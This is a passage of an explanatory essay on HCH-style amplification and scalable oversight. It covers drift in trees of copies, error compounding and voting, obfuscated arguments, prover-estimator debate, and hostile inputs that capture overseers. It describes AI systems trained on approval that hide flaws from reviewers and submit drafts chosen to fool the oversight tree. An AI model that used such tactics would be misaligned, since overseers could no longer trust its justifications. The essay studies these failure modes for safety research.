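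Bowkis and colleagues discuss a plan to have AI agents do alignment research and help people estimate whether the next AI system is safe. One subquestion might be how much people can learn about a much larger model from an experiment on a small one deliberately trained to misbehave. Methods that split a question into pieces usually assume that a person can judge each piece clearly and correctly, but that may not be possible here. Splitting is still worthwhile if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

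The dosing rule raises similar questions. One is fairly clear-cut: whether a trial in which only 4 of 600 patients had kidney disease supports any conclusion about such patients. But good doctors would give different answers about how far results from this hospital apply to a poorer one across the country. A tree made of copies of one doctor may hide the dispute, because a hundred copies will all report her view without any sign that her colleagues disagree.

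The top node must also combine the answers, which is difficult when they depend on each other. Suppose the justification cites ten studies, and each result is twice as likely if the rule is sound as if it is not. A doctor who starts at 50 percent and treats the studies as independent ends up 99.9 percent sure that the rule is sound (the odds are 2¹⁰ to 1). If all ten repeat the result of one blood test, they count as a single piece of evidence, and she should be only about 67 percent sure. She can make this error even if every node described its own study correctly.

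The top node can find some shared assumptions by asking copies to look for them. But Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them do, so comparing them in pairs isn't enough. In physics, later experiments have usually exposed errors that came from shared assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. A tree that reviews the dosing trial gets no data from new patients, so if its nodes share a mistaken view of the evidence, nothing from outside corrects it.

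### Whether failure leads to a refusal or an approval

When short judgments fail to add up to a sound view of a method, the result depends on whether the nodes notice. If a node reports that she couldn't follow an unfamiliar proof, or if the evidence is spread too thinly to convince anyone, HCH refuses to endorse the method. If the nodes don't notice what is missing, HCH approves the method, because every report sounds satisfactory and the top node has no reason to object.

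People often fail to notice flaws in an argument. In Ought's experiment, participants tended to believe what they read, and the average probability for most steps was above 50 percent even when the claim was false. The problem is likely to be worse when the justification is written by an AI system trained to win human approval. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such training concentrates a system's remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, a familiar-looking argument with a missing step is more dangerous than a strange one that alarms readers.

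The hospital can make refusals more likely again by setting a stricter standard, and Ought's results give a rough idea of how many sound methods it would then turn down. Suppose each true claim stands for a sound method and each false claim for an unsound one, and that approving an unsound method does nine times as much harm as approving a sound one does good. Under the less strict setting, the hospital would approve 12 sound methods and 9 unsound ones, for a net loss equal to 69 times the benefit of one sound method. Under the strict setting, it would approve 10 sound methods and 1 unsound one, for a net gain equal to the benefit of one sound method, but it would turn down 14 sound methods. If one more false claim had passed, the strict setting would have been worse than refusing everything.

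## Whether the tree's judgment drifts from the person's

Copies of the doctor could check every page of the justification correctly and still reach a verdict she would disagree with. Suppose each copy describes overdoses in slightly more anxious terms than the reports she has just read. In a tall enough tree, the copy at the top will read that the rule is a menace and refuse it, even though no copy has reported a false number and the doctor accepts risks of the same size every day. This is an example of drift, in which the tree's beliefs or values gradually move away from those of the person it copies, without an attacker.

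Consulting more copies helps with random error, because some copies overestimate a risk, others underestimate it, and their mistakes tend to cancel out. Drift moves the copies in the same direction, so a thousand of them can agree with one another and still misrepresent the doctor's judgment. An attack can do this too, but only if someone or something produces an input that makes the copies misbehave, while drift can arise from the doctor's ordinary habits of reading and writing alone.

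### Short reflection in a deep tree

Long reflection can change a person's priorities, so Christiano proposed limiting it to a few hours, perhaps spent at her own desk under completely normal conditions. He worried that finding herself inside a thought experiment might change her priorities too. A few hours of reflection are easier to predict than a century of it, and they leave less time for unanticipated lines of thought. He expected people to move to more powerful overseers later, in small steps.

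The doctor at each node of the dosing tree seems to benefit from this remedy, since she thinks for an hour and then stops, but her conditions are not quite normal. To use the tree, she has to know that she can consult copies of herself, and a sensible doctor will soon suspect that she is a copy too. She may then wonder whether her patients exist, or spend the hour thinking about what happens to her when it ends. HCHᴾ, the version built from predictions, largely avoids this problem because it predicts a real doctor at her desk.

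Depth causes more trouble because the time limit applies to each copy separately, while a line of thought can continue from one copy to the next. In the ten-level tree that Christiano discussed with cousin_it, each copy has only a day. If each copy asks ten questions one after another and passes on what she has learned, a single line of thought can run through all 1.1 billion copies over about 3 million years. The notes they pass on could change a great deal in that time, even though a day is too short for any one copy to change much.

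The top node is still the doctor as she is today, so she may find an alien conclusion absurd. But that reaction protects her much less if the notes have changed in a direction she finds easy to follow.

### Patterns that keep themselves going

An attractor is a pattern in messages that leads whoever reads them to write more messages with the same pattern. Researchers who worry about drift in HCH look for attractors in both the questions passed down the tree and the answers passed up.

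The first question a node asks, before she has any replies, depends only on the question she received. Following these first questions down the tree therefore means applying the same function repeatedly, and mathematicians have studied where such sequences end up. Many should end with a node who can answer without asking anything, and a tree can finish only if every branch ends this way. Others could go around in circles, for example if the doctor always responds to a question about bleeds by asking about strokes, and to a question about strokes by asking about bleeds. A pattern can also affect the questions without stopping the tree from finishing. For example, a question with a fearful tone may lead a copy to ask her own questions in the same tone, and this may continue until the questions are small enough to answer.

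Answers are harder to analyze because each one depends on the node's question and on all the replies she gets. Probably no small set of replies would make her continue a pattern regardless of her question. But a pattern can have a high chance of surviving each step, and may then last for many levels before it dies out.

A pattern must also survive imperfect copying to last. Cousin_it imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. If the effect depended on exact wording, one mistake by a copy of the person would probably end it, so such an answer is unlikely to spread unless someone designs it to. Alarm survives copying much better, because a worried report tends to produce another however it is worded. If one copy writes too calmly, the next mention of a death can bring the worry back.

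For this reason, the most likely attractors in a tree of people look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature. One example is a way of framing the problem. If a colleague described the dosing rule as mainly a question about lawsuits, the doctor might keep thinking of it that way, though she would never have done so on her own. Other candidates are emotional tones, apparent solutions that seem too important not to pass on, and persuasive arguments that the copies should be working on something else. A very good joke or a seductive conspiracy theory might also spread, even among copies who had resolved to stick to their work.

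Some attractors could be helpful, since careful answers may encourage more careful answers. Christiano's suspicion that caution reinforces itself is in effect a hope for such an attractor. But checking a proof carefully is quite different from weighing a patient's interests carefully, so no single pattern of good reasoning is likely to suit every question, whereas almost any question can be answered with alarm.

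### Copies, short messages and luck

Because the tree consists of copies of one doctor, it has no colleague with a different temperament to catch the doctor's mistakes. If the doctor has a weakness for a certain kind of argument, every copy has it, and a pattern that spreads through one part of the tree can spread through all of it. In an ordinary hospital, an alarming report sooner or later reaches someone who isn't easily alarmed and who ends the panic by asking how many patients were affected.

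Short messages make this worse. When the doctor returns to a problem the next morning, she brings her memories, her mood and her half-formed doubts. A copy gets only a page, so she can't tell whether the writer felt uneasy about the conclusion. The writer was also under some pressure to produce an answer rather than a list of doubts.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, describes a similar problem. These agents often compress the record of their earlier work to save space. This can silently erase safety constraints they received at the start, because a constraint seems irrelevant until the agent breaks it. The survey also treats goal drift as a separate problem from declining accuracy. Copies of the doctor have an advantage because each starts with her values and the hospital's standing instructions. But if the doctor at the top node adds her own condition,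 such as taking special care with the frailest patients, the copies below can lose it in the same way.

Researchers who make this argument conclude that HCH depends heavily on philosophical luck. If the doctor starts with an unhelpful way of thinking about a moral question, every copy starts with it too and will interpret the replies she gets in those terms. People rarely make much philosophical progress in an hour, or even in two weeks. If, to get past this, the doctor asks her copies to search widely for arguments that might change her mind, they will find persuasive arguments, which need not be good ones. The deeper and more exploratory the search, the more likely it is to return an attractor.

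Luck matters most for questions that more facts would not resolve, such as how many bleeds to accept to prevent one stroke, and little for questions that someone can settle by counting.

### A toy calculation

A simple model shows how drift could build up with depth. The figures in it are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for people. Suppose each node reads one report from the level below. If that report is free of a certain distorted frame, she picks up the frame anyway with probability 0.01. If the report has the frame, she loses it with probability 0.05, perhaps because she stops to ask what the patients would want. If xₙ is the probability that a report has the frame after n levels, then

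xₙ₊₁ = 0.01(1 − xₙ) + 0.95xₙ = 0.01 + 0.94xₙ

Starting from zero, the distorted share is about 7.7 percent after 10 levels and 15.9 percent after 50, and it approaches 16.7 percent. This limit is the first probability divided by the sum of the two, 0.01/0.06. It doesn't depend on the starting point, so even if every report on the lowest level had the frame, the share would fall to 16.7 percent in a tall enough tree. Other probabilities give very different results:

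| Chance of picking up the frame | Chance of losing it | After 10 levels | After 50 levels | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 7.7% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.6% | 39.5% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 38.4% | 79.6% | 83.3% |

Recovery matters most in deep trees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models a chain of agents with no recovery, in which each agent loses 3 percent of the user's intent. The chain loses about 14 percent after five agents, 26 percent after ten, and nearly everything if it is long enough. Assuming no recovery is reasonable for a fact that nobody wrote down, but it is too pessimistic for the doctor's values, because each copy of her already has them.

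Strong emotion or a flattering argument would probably raise the chance that a node picks up a frame, while access to the original pages would raise the chance that it loses one. The number of reports each node reads also matters. If 7.7 percent of reports are alarming and a node reads ten independent ones, there is about a 55 percent chance that at least one is alarming. If one is enough to alarm the person at that node, the frame spreads much faster than in the toy calculation. If she goes along with the majority, an uncommon frame will usually disappear.

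### Measurements in chains of language models

Most direct measurements of this kind of drift come from language models, which researchers can run many times from the same starting state. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of 50 steps, a method borrowed from the study of human culture. They tested six models on 20 starting texts. At each step, the model rephrased the text, took inspiration from it or continued it.

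To find attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text, such as its length, from the same property of the starting text. If the line has intercept I and slope s, the attractor lies at I/(1 − s) and its strength is 1 − s. The toy calculation has the same form, with an attractor at 16.7 percent and a strength of about 0.95 over 50 levels.

Attractors were strongest when the model had the most freedom. Attraction was strongest when the model continued a text, weaker when it took inspiration from one, and weakest when it rephrased one. A single step was often a poor guide to the whole chain. In one comparison, Mistral's texts were less toxic than a Llama model's after the first step, but much more toxic after nine. The hospital plans to check the tree by showing the doctor one node's work at a time, so she might approve every step she sees without noticing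 that they all lean slightly the same way.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran 100-step chains in which Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash had to share the important parts of each message with the next agent. They tracked 26 details from a news article about library repairs. On average, about 9 survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but hedges had a half-life of one step.

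The reader of page 1,204 in the dosing tree wrote a hedge of this kind when she said she couldn't tell whether an assumption about kidneys mattered. Two more levels of copies would rewrite her report before it reached the top node. If each rewrite kept half of all hedges, only a quarter would reach the top. Copies of a careful doctor told to preserve doubts should do much better, but even a shallow tree can lose hedges this way, because they are among the first things dropped in a rewrite.

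Ghafouri and Ferrara also started chains from ten texts about artificial sweeteners, which made the same factual claims with anything from extreme caution to absolute certainty. After 100 steps, the range of expressed certainty had shrunk by 87.5 percent, and all ten texts expressed moderate confidence. In another test, the starting text presented three views on data privacy, each as involving trade-offs. On average, fewer than one of the three views survived, and 41 percent of the final texts no longer mentioned a trade-off. Human readers found text that had passed through these chains more credible and polished than the originals, though they remembered fewer facts from it. A top node might therefore trust her reports more because they had lost information.

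Conversations between copies of one model bear more directly on the lack of variety in HCH. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model talked with a copy of itself, the style and content of its messages moved toward a region characteristic of that model, largely regardless of the topic. This also happened when the copies were not assigned sides to argue.

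Some of these end states look like exaggerated versions of ordinary habits. In 2025, as Ko and Geiping recount, Anthropic reported that more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of its Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. This may have happened because each copy returned the other's warmth slightly more strongly. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that four other models, from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Qwen, reached similar states in the first half of their dialogues and stayed there. But when Ko and Geiping assigned no sides, each model settled at its own level of support for a position instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

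### How far this applies to people

These experiments show that repeated message-passing can produce drift without any attacker, but they are much weaker evidence about where a tree of human copies would end up. Ghafouri and Ferrara's models muted strong emotions and moderated overconfident claims. Earlier research on human retelling, which they review, found that people also simplify and lose track of sources, but that emotional content spreads more easily and uncertainty fades with repetition. Drift toward alarm is therefore more plausible for doctors than for Gemini.

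*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) offers a closer comparison with people. When researchers repeatedly retrained a model on text from its previous version, separate runs converged on similar, more regular language. Laboratory experiments in which each person learns from the previous one have found a similar bias toward regularity. Filtering the text for quality halved the estimated rate of convergence, which suggests that checks between levels of the tree could slow drift without stopping it.

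Human chains normally use a different person at each step, because a real participant would remember her earlier turns. So nobody has tested the situation HCH describes, in which one person passes messages to fresh copies of herself. The evidence from language models applies more directly to a system the hospital could build, in which models would stand in for most of the copies.

Such a system can also include precautions against drift. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly studied repeated translation, found that less random output and more restrictive instructions reduce distortion but don't eliminate it. Many of these experiments also gave models open-ended tasks or no way to look back at the original, whereas nodes in the dosing tree have a definite question and can open any page.

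### Whether human research would drift too

Defenders of HCH reply that if people can solve a problem by thinking about it, a sufficiently faithful and well-organized imitation of them should be able to solve it too. If the imitation is bound to settle on strange conclusions, then our own research is presumably heading toward them as well. A doctor who thinks about a dosing rule for ten years also passes messages to her future self, and she can also get stuck in a bad way of framing the problem.

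Critics accept that a normal human life also has attractors, but say HCH differs because it has only one kind of mind, sends very little from one copy to the next, and expects every message to be an answer. Defenders reply that the copies can decide what counts as an answer. For example, if the person at the top node wants the most useful thoughts that a chain of 1,000 copies could have about the rule, she can ask a copy for the best thoughts from a chain of 999, study the reply, and spend her remaining time improving it. Reading notes takes longer than remembering, and some intuitions won't survive being written down, but giving each copy a longer session would partly make up for this.

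The reply shows that drift is no reason to prefer unaided human judgment in every case. But human research and HCH may drift at different rates. In the terms of the toy calculation, human researchers probably have a higher chance of losing a bad frame, because colleagues argue with them and experiments give them unexpected results. A real doctor with an exaggerated fear of overdoses would see patient after patient do well on the new rule, while her copies have only the trial data they started with.

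### Several people, and the cost of caution

A small team at each node would make it harder for one person's weakness to spread, and would add expertise. A calm colleague who read the reports on every fifth level might also help. Defenders have suggested imitating the whole community of AI safety researchers, but not the whole world, because hostile AI systems might then insert something.

Some members of a mixed group influence it more than others, however. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, their final messages were on average 23.6 percent closer together than when each model talked with its own copy, but some models moved much further than others. Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners and drew them toward its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was the easiest to pull. If people behave similarly, a team's view could end up close to that of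 its most stubborn member, even if that member isn't the wisest.

The hospital could instead keep the tree shallow and its questions narrow. Perez and colleagues' results suggest there is less drift on constrained tasks. But a shallow tree may be too small to process what the AI system knows. The person at a node with a very narrow question may also not understand what her answer is for, like the helpers who raised a video's views by counting each one three times.

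A stricter precaution is to tell nodes to refuse whole subjects on which people reason badly, such as politics. This might be acceptable for a tree that only does technical research and leaves moral questions for later. It doesn't work for a test of endorsement, because the doctor cannot judge whether a rule is acceptable without deciding whose risks matter and how much.

The hospital would not want to prevent every change of view either, since a tree that never departed from the doctor's present opinions would only repeat them. If the tree changed its view because it learned, for example, that the rule was hardly tested on patients with kidney disease, it can usually show her the records behind the change. If the top node refuses only because a long series of reports expressed more and more worry, the hospital can trace the worry back through the tree and will find no record that accounts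 for it.

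## How single mistakes spread through the tree

One wrong number can change the tree's verdict as easily as drift can. If the copy who counted 4 trial patients with kidney disease had misread a column and written 400, the top node would have lost her main reason for refusing the dosing rule. HCH assumes perfect copies of the doctor, so each copy makes mistakes as often as she does. Training a model to imitate her can add more.

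### The arithmetic of 334 nodes

Suppose each of the tree's 334 nodes has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake, independently of the others, and any mistake spoils the verdict. The chance that no node makes a mistake is 0.99^334, or about 3.5 percent. A doctor who is right 99 times out of 100 is doing very well, but a tree of her copies would still reach a spoiled verdict about 96.5 percent of the time.

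The usual remedy is to put each question to three copies and take the majority answer. The earlier formula for a majority of three, 3p² − 2p³, gives an error rate of about 0.03 percent per question, which raises the chance of a clean run to about 90 percent. The tree then needs 1,002 nodes. These figures assume that the votes are counted without mistakes.

If all the copies make one fifth of their mistakes together, the majority is wrong at least 0.2 percent of the time, and the chance of a clean run falls to about 48 percent. Even an unlimited number of copies would raise it only to 51 percent.

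| Who answers each question | Chance of a wrong answer | Chance of a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 3.5% |
| Three copies, no shared mistakes | 0.03% | 90% |
| Three copies, one fifth of mistakes shared | 0.22% | 48% |
| Unlimited copies, one fifth of mistakes shared | 0.20% | 51% |

For copies of one person, one fifth is probably too low. If the doctor wrongly believes that a certain antibiotic is safe with blood thinners, every copy believes it. And if her answer depends only on her question and the replies she gets, as in the simplest finite trees, three copies with the same question will give the same answer, so voting achieves nothing.

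The hospital could vary the copies' circumstances by rewording the question, changing the order of the pages, or telling one copy to look for reasons against the rule. This should help with lapses of attention, but it won't correct a false belief. On questions the doctor usually gets wrong, voting does harm, because a majority is more likely to be wrong than a single copy.

### Which mistakes matter

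An average run of the tree would contain about three mistakes, but many such mistakes would be harmless, so it is too pessimistic to assume that any mistake spoils the verdict. For example, three reports mentioned the assumption about patients' kidneys, so the tree would probably have found that assumption even if the reader of page 1,204 had missed it. If only one mistake in ten affects the verdict, the chance of a good run without voting is about 72 percent.

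Relatively few nodes can hide a flaw. Suppose the justification has one fatal flaw, confined to a single page. A report of it must pass through the node that reads the page, the two nodes above her, and the top node. If each of these four handles it correctly 99 percent of the time, the report gets through 96 percent of the time. A mistake by any of the other 330 nodes can't hide this flaw, although a false alarm from one of them might lead the top node to reject a sound rule.

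But readers surely miss subtle flaws more often than 1 percent of the time. If this reader has a 20 percent chance of missing the flaw, the chance that the top node hears of it drops to 78 percent. Majority voting is a poor remedy. With three such readers who miss flaws independently, the chance that at least two notice it is about 90 percent, but the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. The node above should therefore look into any objection, even if the other two readers saw nothing wrong. This will produce more false alarms, but she can open the page and check each one.

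### A million steps without a mistake

Voting can be very effective on suitable work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In tests earlier that year, leading language models that had to produce the whole solution usually managed five or six disks and failed almost completely beyond that.

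Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received a strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system kept asking for answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one wins with probability

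1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the required lead. Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong and the mistakes are independent. A system that accepted the first answer each time would almost certainly fail somewhere in a million moves. A required lead of two gives about a 35 percent chance of finishing without a mistake, and a lead of three gives 99.9 percent. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting. The real run finished with no mistakes.

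Wrong answers rarely coincided, which helped. In two earlier runs over the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. But in the full run, the first two answers to a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, at least when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers. Discarding these answers, which were treated as signs that the model had become confused, removed many of the coincidences, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

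The puzzle has several features that the dosing question lacks. Every call receives a strategy that works. Under that strategy each move has one right answer, so researchers can measure the model's error rate before they start. Right answers match exactly, so a program can count the votes. The next call also needs only a short list of disk positions to have the full state of the puzzle.

The dosing tree has some work of this kind, such as recalculating the doses for 600 patients. But nobody has an answer key for whether a risk is acceptable, so the hospital can't measure how often the doctor misjudges this. Two careful reports on the same ten pages will almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues separate execution (following a plan) from insight (coming up with one), and their million-step run tested only execution.

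Results are more mixed when AI agents work on less orderly tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing agents, while keeping tools, instructions and computing budgets the same. When agents worked separately and the system pooled their outputs, errors in the record of their work grew 17.2-fold. With a coordinator who checked the work, they grew 4.4-fold. These figures are for errors along the way, not for wrong final answers. HCH is closer to the arrangement with a coordinator, since the person at each node reads the reports from below before writing her own.

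Teams helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The best team did 80.8 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to divide, while the worst did 70 percent worse on planning tasks where each step limits the next. Judging the dosing rule involves both kinds of work.

### Panels of copies

Christiano proposed a form of voting, which he calls reliability amplification, for work in which good answers can differ. He meant it mainly as a defense against a copy who stops trying to help, rather than one who misreads a number. He gives the example that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Combining agents makes such failures more likely to affect a decision. If a decision relies on ten agents, each of which goes bad 1 percent of the time, and one bad agent is enough to ruin it, nearly 10 percent of decisions will be bad.

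In his scheme, three agents discuss a question, and then each proposes an action. Each agent votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If e is the chance that an agent is bad, the probability that a panel has two or more bad agents is about 3e², and such a panel will probably choose a bad proposal. The probability that it has exactly one bad agent is about 3e. If the panel chose at random in that case, it would pick the bad proposal a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would be about e, no better than relying on one agent. So the scheme helps only if good agents can recognize good proposals better than chance.

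If e is 1 percent, about 2.9 percent of panels have exactly one bad agent. If that agent's proposal never wins, the failure rate is 0.03 percent, the same as for a majority vote with independent mistakes. If it wins one time in ten, the failure rate is about 0.32 percent, and the dosing tree has a 34 percent chance of a clean run. The hospital could then treat each panel as a single agent and group three of them into a larger panel, so that nine copies work on every question. If these larger panels reject bad proposals equally well, the failure rate falls to 0.1 percent and the chance of a clean run rises to 72 percent.

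A simple majority vote counts matching answers, whereas approval voting lets a copy support a report that she would have written differently. This helps only if she can tell that the other report is good. Christiano imagines an agent who picks at random among 100 answers, 99 good and one bad. If the agents with good answers can't agree with each other at all, there may be no way to identify the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1 percent.

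Work that takes several steps is harder. Three copies might each have a sensible but different plan for reviewing the rule. If the panel follows one copy's plan and she then fails, the other two may not know how to finish it. Christiano's scheme therefore requires the copies to agree on shared notes that any of them could continue from.

It also requires agents of roughly equal ability, because two ordinary people would have little hope of controlling a discussion with a malicious superintelligence. Copies of one doctor meet this condition easily. But the discussion takes time they could have spent reading, and a panel doesn't protect against an attack that makes every copy misbehave.

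Discussion may also spread one copy's mistake to all the others. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper on groups of AI agents, reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected hardly any errors, while small models stayed more independent. It argues that more capable models give more persuasive reasons, which makes the others more likely to defer. A doctor might not defer to her copies in the same way, but the hospital could reduce the risk by having each copy write down her answer before discussion starts.

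Christiano hoped to alternate between combining agents, which makes them more capable but less reliable, and forming panels, which does the reverse. Suppose combining ten agents raises the failure rate from e to 10e, and a panel that always rejects lone bad proposals reduces it to 3(10e)², or 300e². The failure rate falls overall only if e is below 1/300. Agents that start at 0.1 percent improve to 0.03 percent, while agents that start at 1 percent worsen to 3 percent. If the panels were less perceptive, they would have to be larger or the starting rate lower still. Christiano thought it quite plausible that the gains would outweigh the losses, but he wasn't sure. He warned that if they don't, cascading failures could be fatal to the idea of building a powerful aligned agent out of weaker ones.

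### Flaws that nobody can find

Voting and panels help most when a copy who looks at the right page can see what is wrong with it. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes "obfuscated arguments", for which this isn't true. In their debates, human experts argued for opposite answers before a human judge. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate, though both knew that the conclusion was false.

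A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A standard test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but she can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the ranges into smaller ones, almost every claim the judge could check will be true.

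Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test. But they found similar arguments for every physics question they were studying, including questions about icebergs and a ball on a string. To make such an argument, a debater picks a claim that sounds relevant, is probably true if his answer is right, and is about 50 percent likely to be true if his answer is wrong. He argues for the claim, uses it to support his answer, and repeats the process. If his answer is wrong, he soon has several false claims to build on, none of which stands out as false.

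Suppose the justification for the dosing rule divides patients into 3,000 groups by age, weight, kidney function and other medicines, and has a separate page for each group with an argument that the dose is safe, but one group will get overdoses. The AI system has learned from the overall pattern in its records that some group is in danger, but it can't tell which. Each page relies on a handful of similar patients and a reasonable-looking curve, so the page about the endangered group looks much like the rest.

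Each of the 300 readers reports that she is 99 percent sure her ten pages are right. If the top node is swayed by the fact that every part passed, she approves the rule. If she multiplies the probabilities as though they were independent, she gets only about a 5 percent chance that all the pages are right, and refuses. But she would get the same reports about a flawless justification, so she has to approve both or refuse both.

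An unlimited tree could expose some of these flaws by brute force. It could factor RSA-2048 by having one copy try each possible factor, but this would take about 10³⁰⁸ copies. For a tree that anyone could run, Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believe that no such argument supports many important decisions.

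### When spot checks are enough

The number of random checks a reviewer needs depends on whether there is one flaw or many. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes a reviewer who checks small parts of an AI system's claim and sometimes makes mistakes. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the reviewer does a check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The reviewer rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it after enough passes to keep her chance of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen limit.

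Suppose the hospital sets the limit at 5 percent. If an unsound justification might have only one flawed page in 3,000, a reviewer who never makes mistakes would need about 9,000 random checks, three times the number needed to read every page. If every unsound justification had flaws on at least one page in ten, a reviewer who is right 99 percent of the time would need only 29 checks.

More checks also give a sound justification more chances to be rejected by mistake. With those 29 checks, it has at least a 75 percent chance of passing, provided the AI system supplies whatever she needs for each check. For a reviewer who is right only 90 percent of the time, the number of checks rises to 32 and the minimum chance drops to about 3 percent. These figures also assume she can recognize a flawed page when she sees one, which she can't do with an obfuscated argument.

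### A debate that rewards honest doubt

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which a debater can win without finding the flaw. One AI system, the prover, claims an answer and splits it into subclaims. A second, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover chooses one subclaim to examine further and must say whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. This repeats with smaller and smaller claims until a person judges the last one. The prover earns a reward for exposing an error in a probability only if it correctly said whether that probability was too high or too low.

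Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true subclaim, but the estimate for it is off by only 10 points, so the prover earns little. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is only about 1 point. The estimator loses very little by spreading its doubt evenly across the subclaims, whereas in the earlier debates the honest side had to find the flaw.

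Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover without needing vastly more computing power. Their bound on this extra computing power grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each round, so that number has to stay small. An honest prover can also win if it knows the answers to all its subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. An early version of the proof relied on a faulty definition of stability, which three of the researchers later found and corrected.

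One example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. If two thirds of the studies are favorable, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that needs all 300 of its steps to be right has ρ = 300, since a different step could fail each time. Stability also affects how many training debates the debaters need before they learn anything useful. That number grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, it is about 64 for ρ = 4 and 27 million for ρ = 300.

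Without stability, the debate remains safe but becomes less useful. An honest estimator can still defeat false arguments, but a true argument may also lose, even when both systems know the answer. The original problem of telling an honest but fragile argument from an obfuscated one therefore remains. The guarantees also hold only on average over many questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors in human judgment to later work.

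The justification with 3,000 patient groups is extremely fragile, because one bad page is enough to make the rule unsafe. Under this kind of debate, the hospital would probably have to refuse the rule even if every page were right. It could then ask the AI system for a justification based on several separate lines of evidence, such as a larger trial, laboratory measurements of how patients clear the drug, and records from hospitals with similar rules.

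## How hostile inputs could capture the tree

Some inputs, called attacks, could make even a careful person misbehave consistently, so every copy of that person who received the same attack would misbehave too. Christiano's example is a clever argument that convinces a copy of him to sabotage the group's work. The panels he proposed for rare lapses don't help against attacks, because they rely on copies failing at different times.

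Voting can even make an attack more effective. Suppose a passage in the justification would lead the doctor to approve an unsound dosing rule nine times out of ten. If three copies of the doctor read the passage and vote, the majority will approve the rule 97 percent of the time.

An attack could be a misleading argument, a threat, or a fault in the software that displays the messages. Christiano expects any version of human judgment to have many such weaknesses, as complicated computer systems usually do. A captured copy may also be able to capture others, because she knows exactly how they think and can write her report to win them over.

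### Where an attack could enter

The most obvious way for hostile input to enter the tree is through the rule and its 3,000-page justification. If the AI system that wrote them learned from doctors' approval, its training favored whatever won that approval, including any tricks that worked. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive the hospital.

Attacks could also arrive in outside information, such as trial records, a website or a message from another AI system. A hostile AI system or a company that profits from the rule might plant an attack there.

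The tree's own searches are a less obvious source of hostile inputs. A copy may run software that looks through billions of possible proofs or designs, and one of them may affect her in a way that nothing in a medical library would. A reader who picks library books at random is unlikely to find one that changes her whole outlook, but she is much more likely to if something is choosing the books for their effect on her.

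### Searching for approval

The danger is greatest when a system searches for whatever the tree will approve of most, as max-HCH does. Suppose one in a million possible justifications would fool the tree into approving an unsound rule. If the system writes one justification without regard to how the tree will react, the chance that it fools the tree is one in a million. If the system instead writes ten million drafts and submits the one it expects the tree to rate highest, there is a 99.995 percent chance that at least one draft would fool the tree. The system may well submit that draft, since an honest one would have to include the rule's weaknesses.

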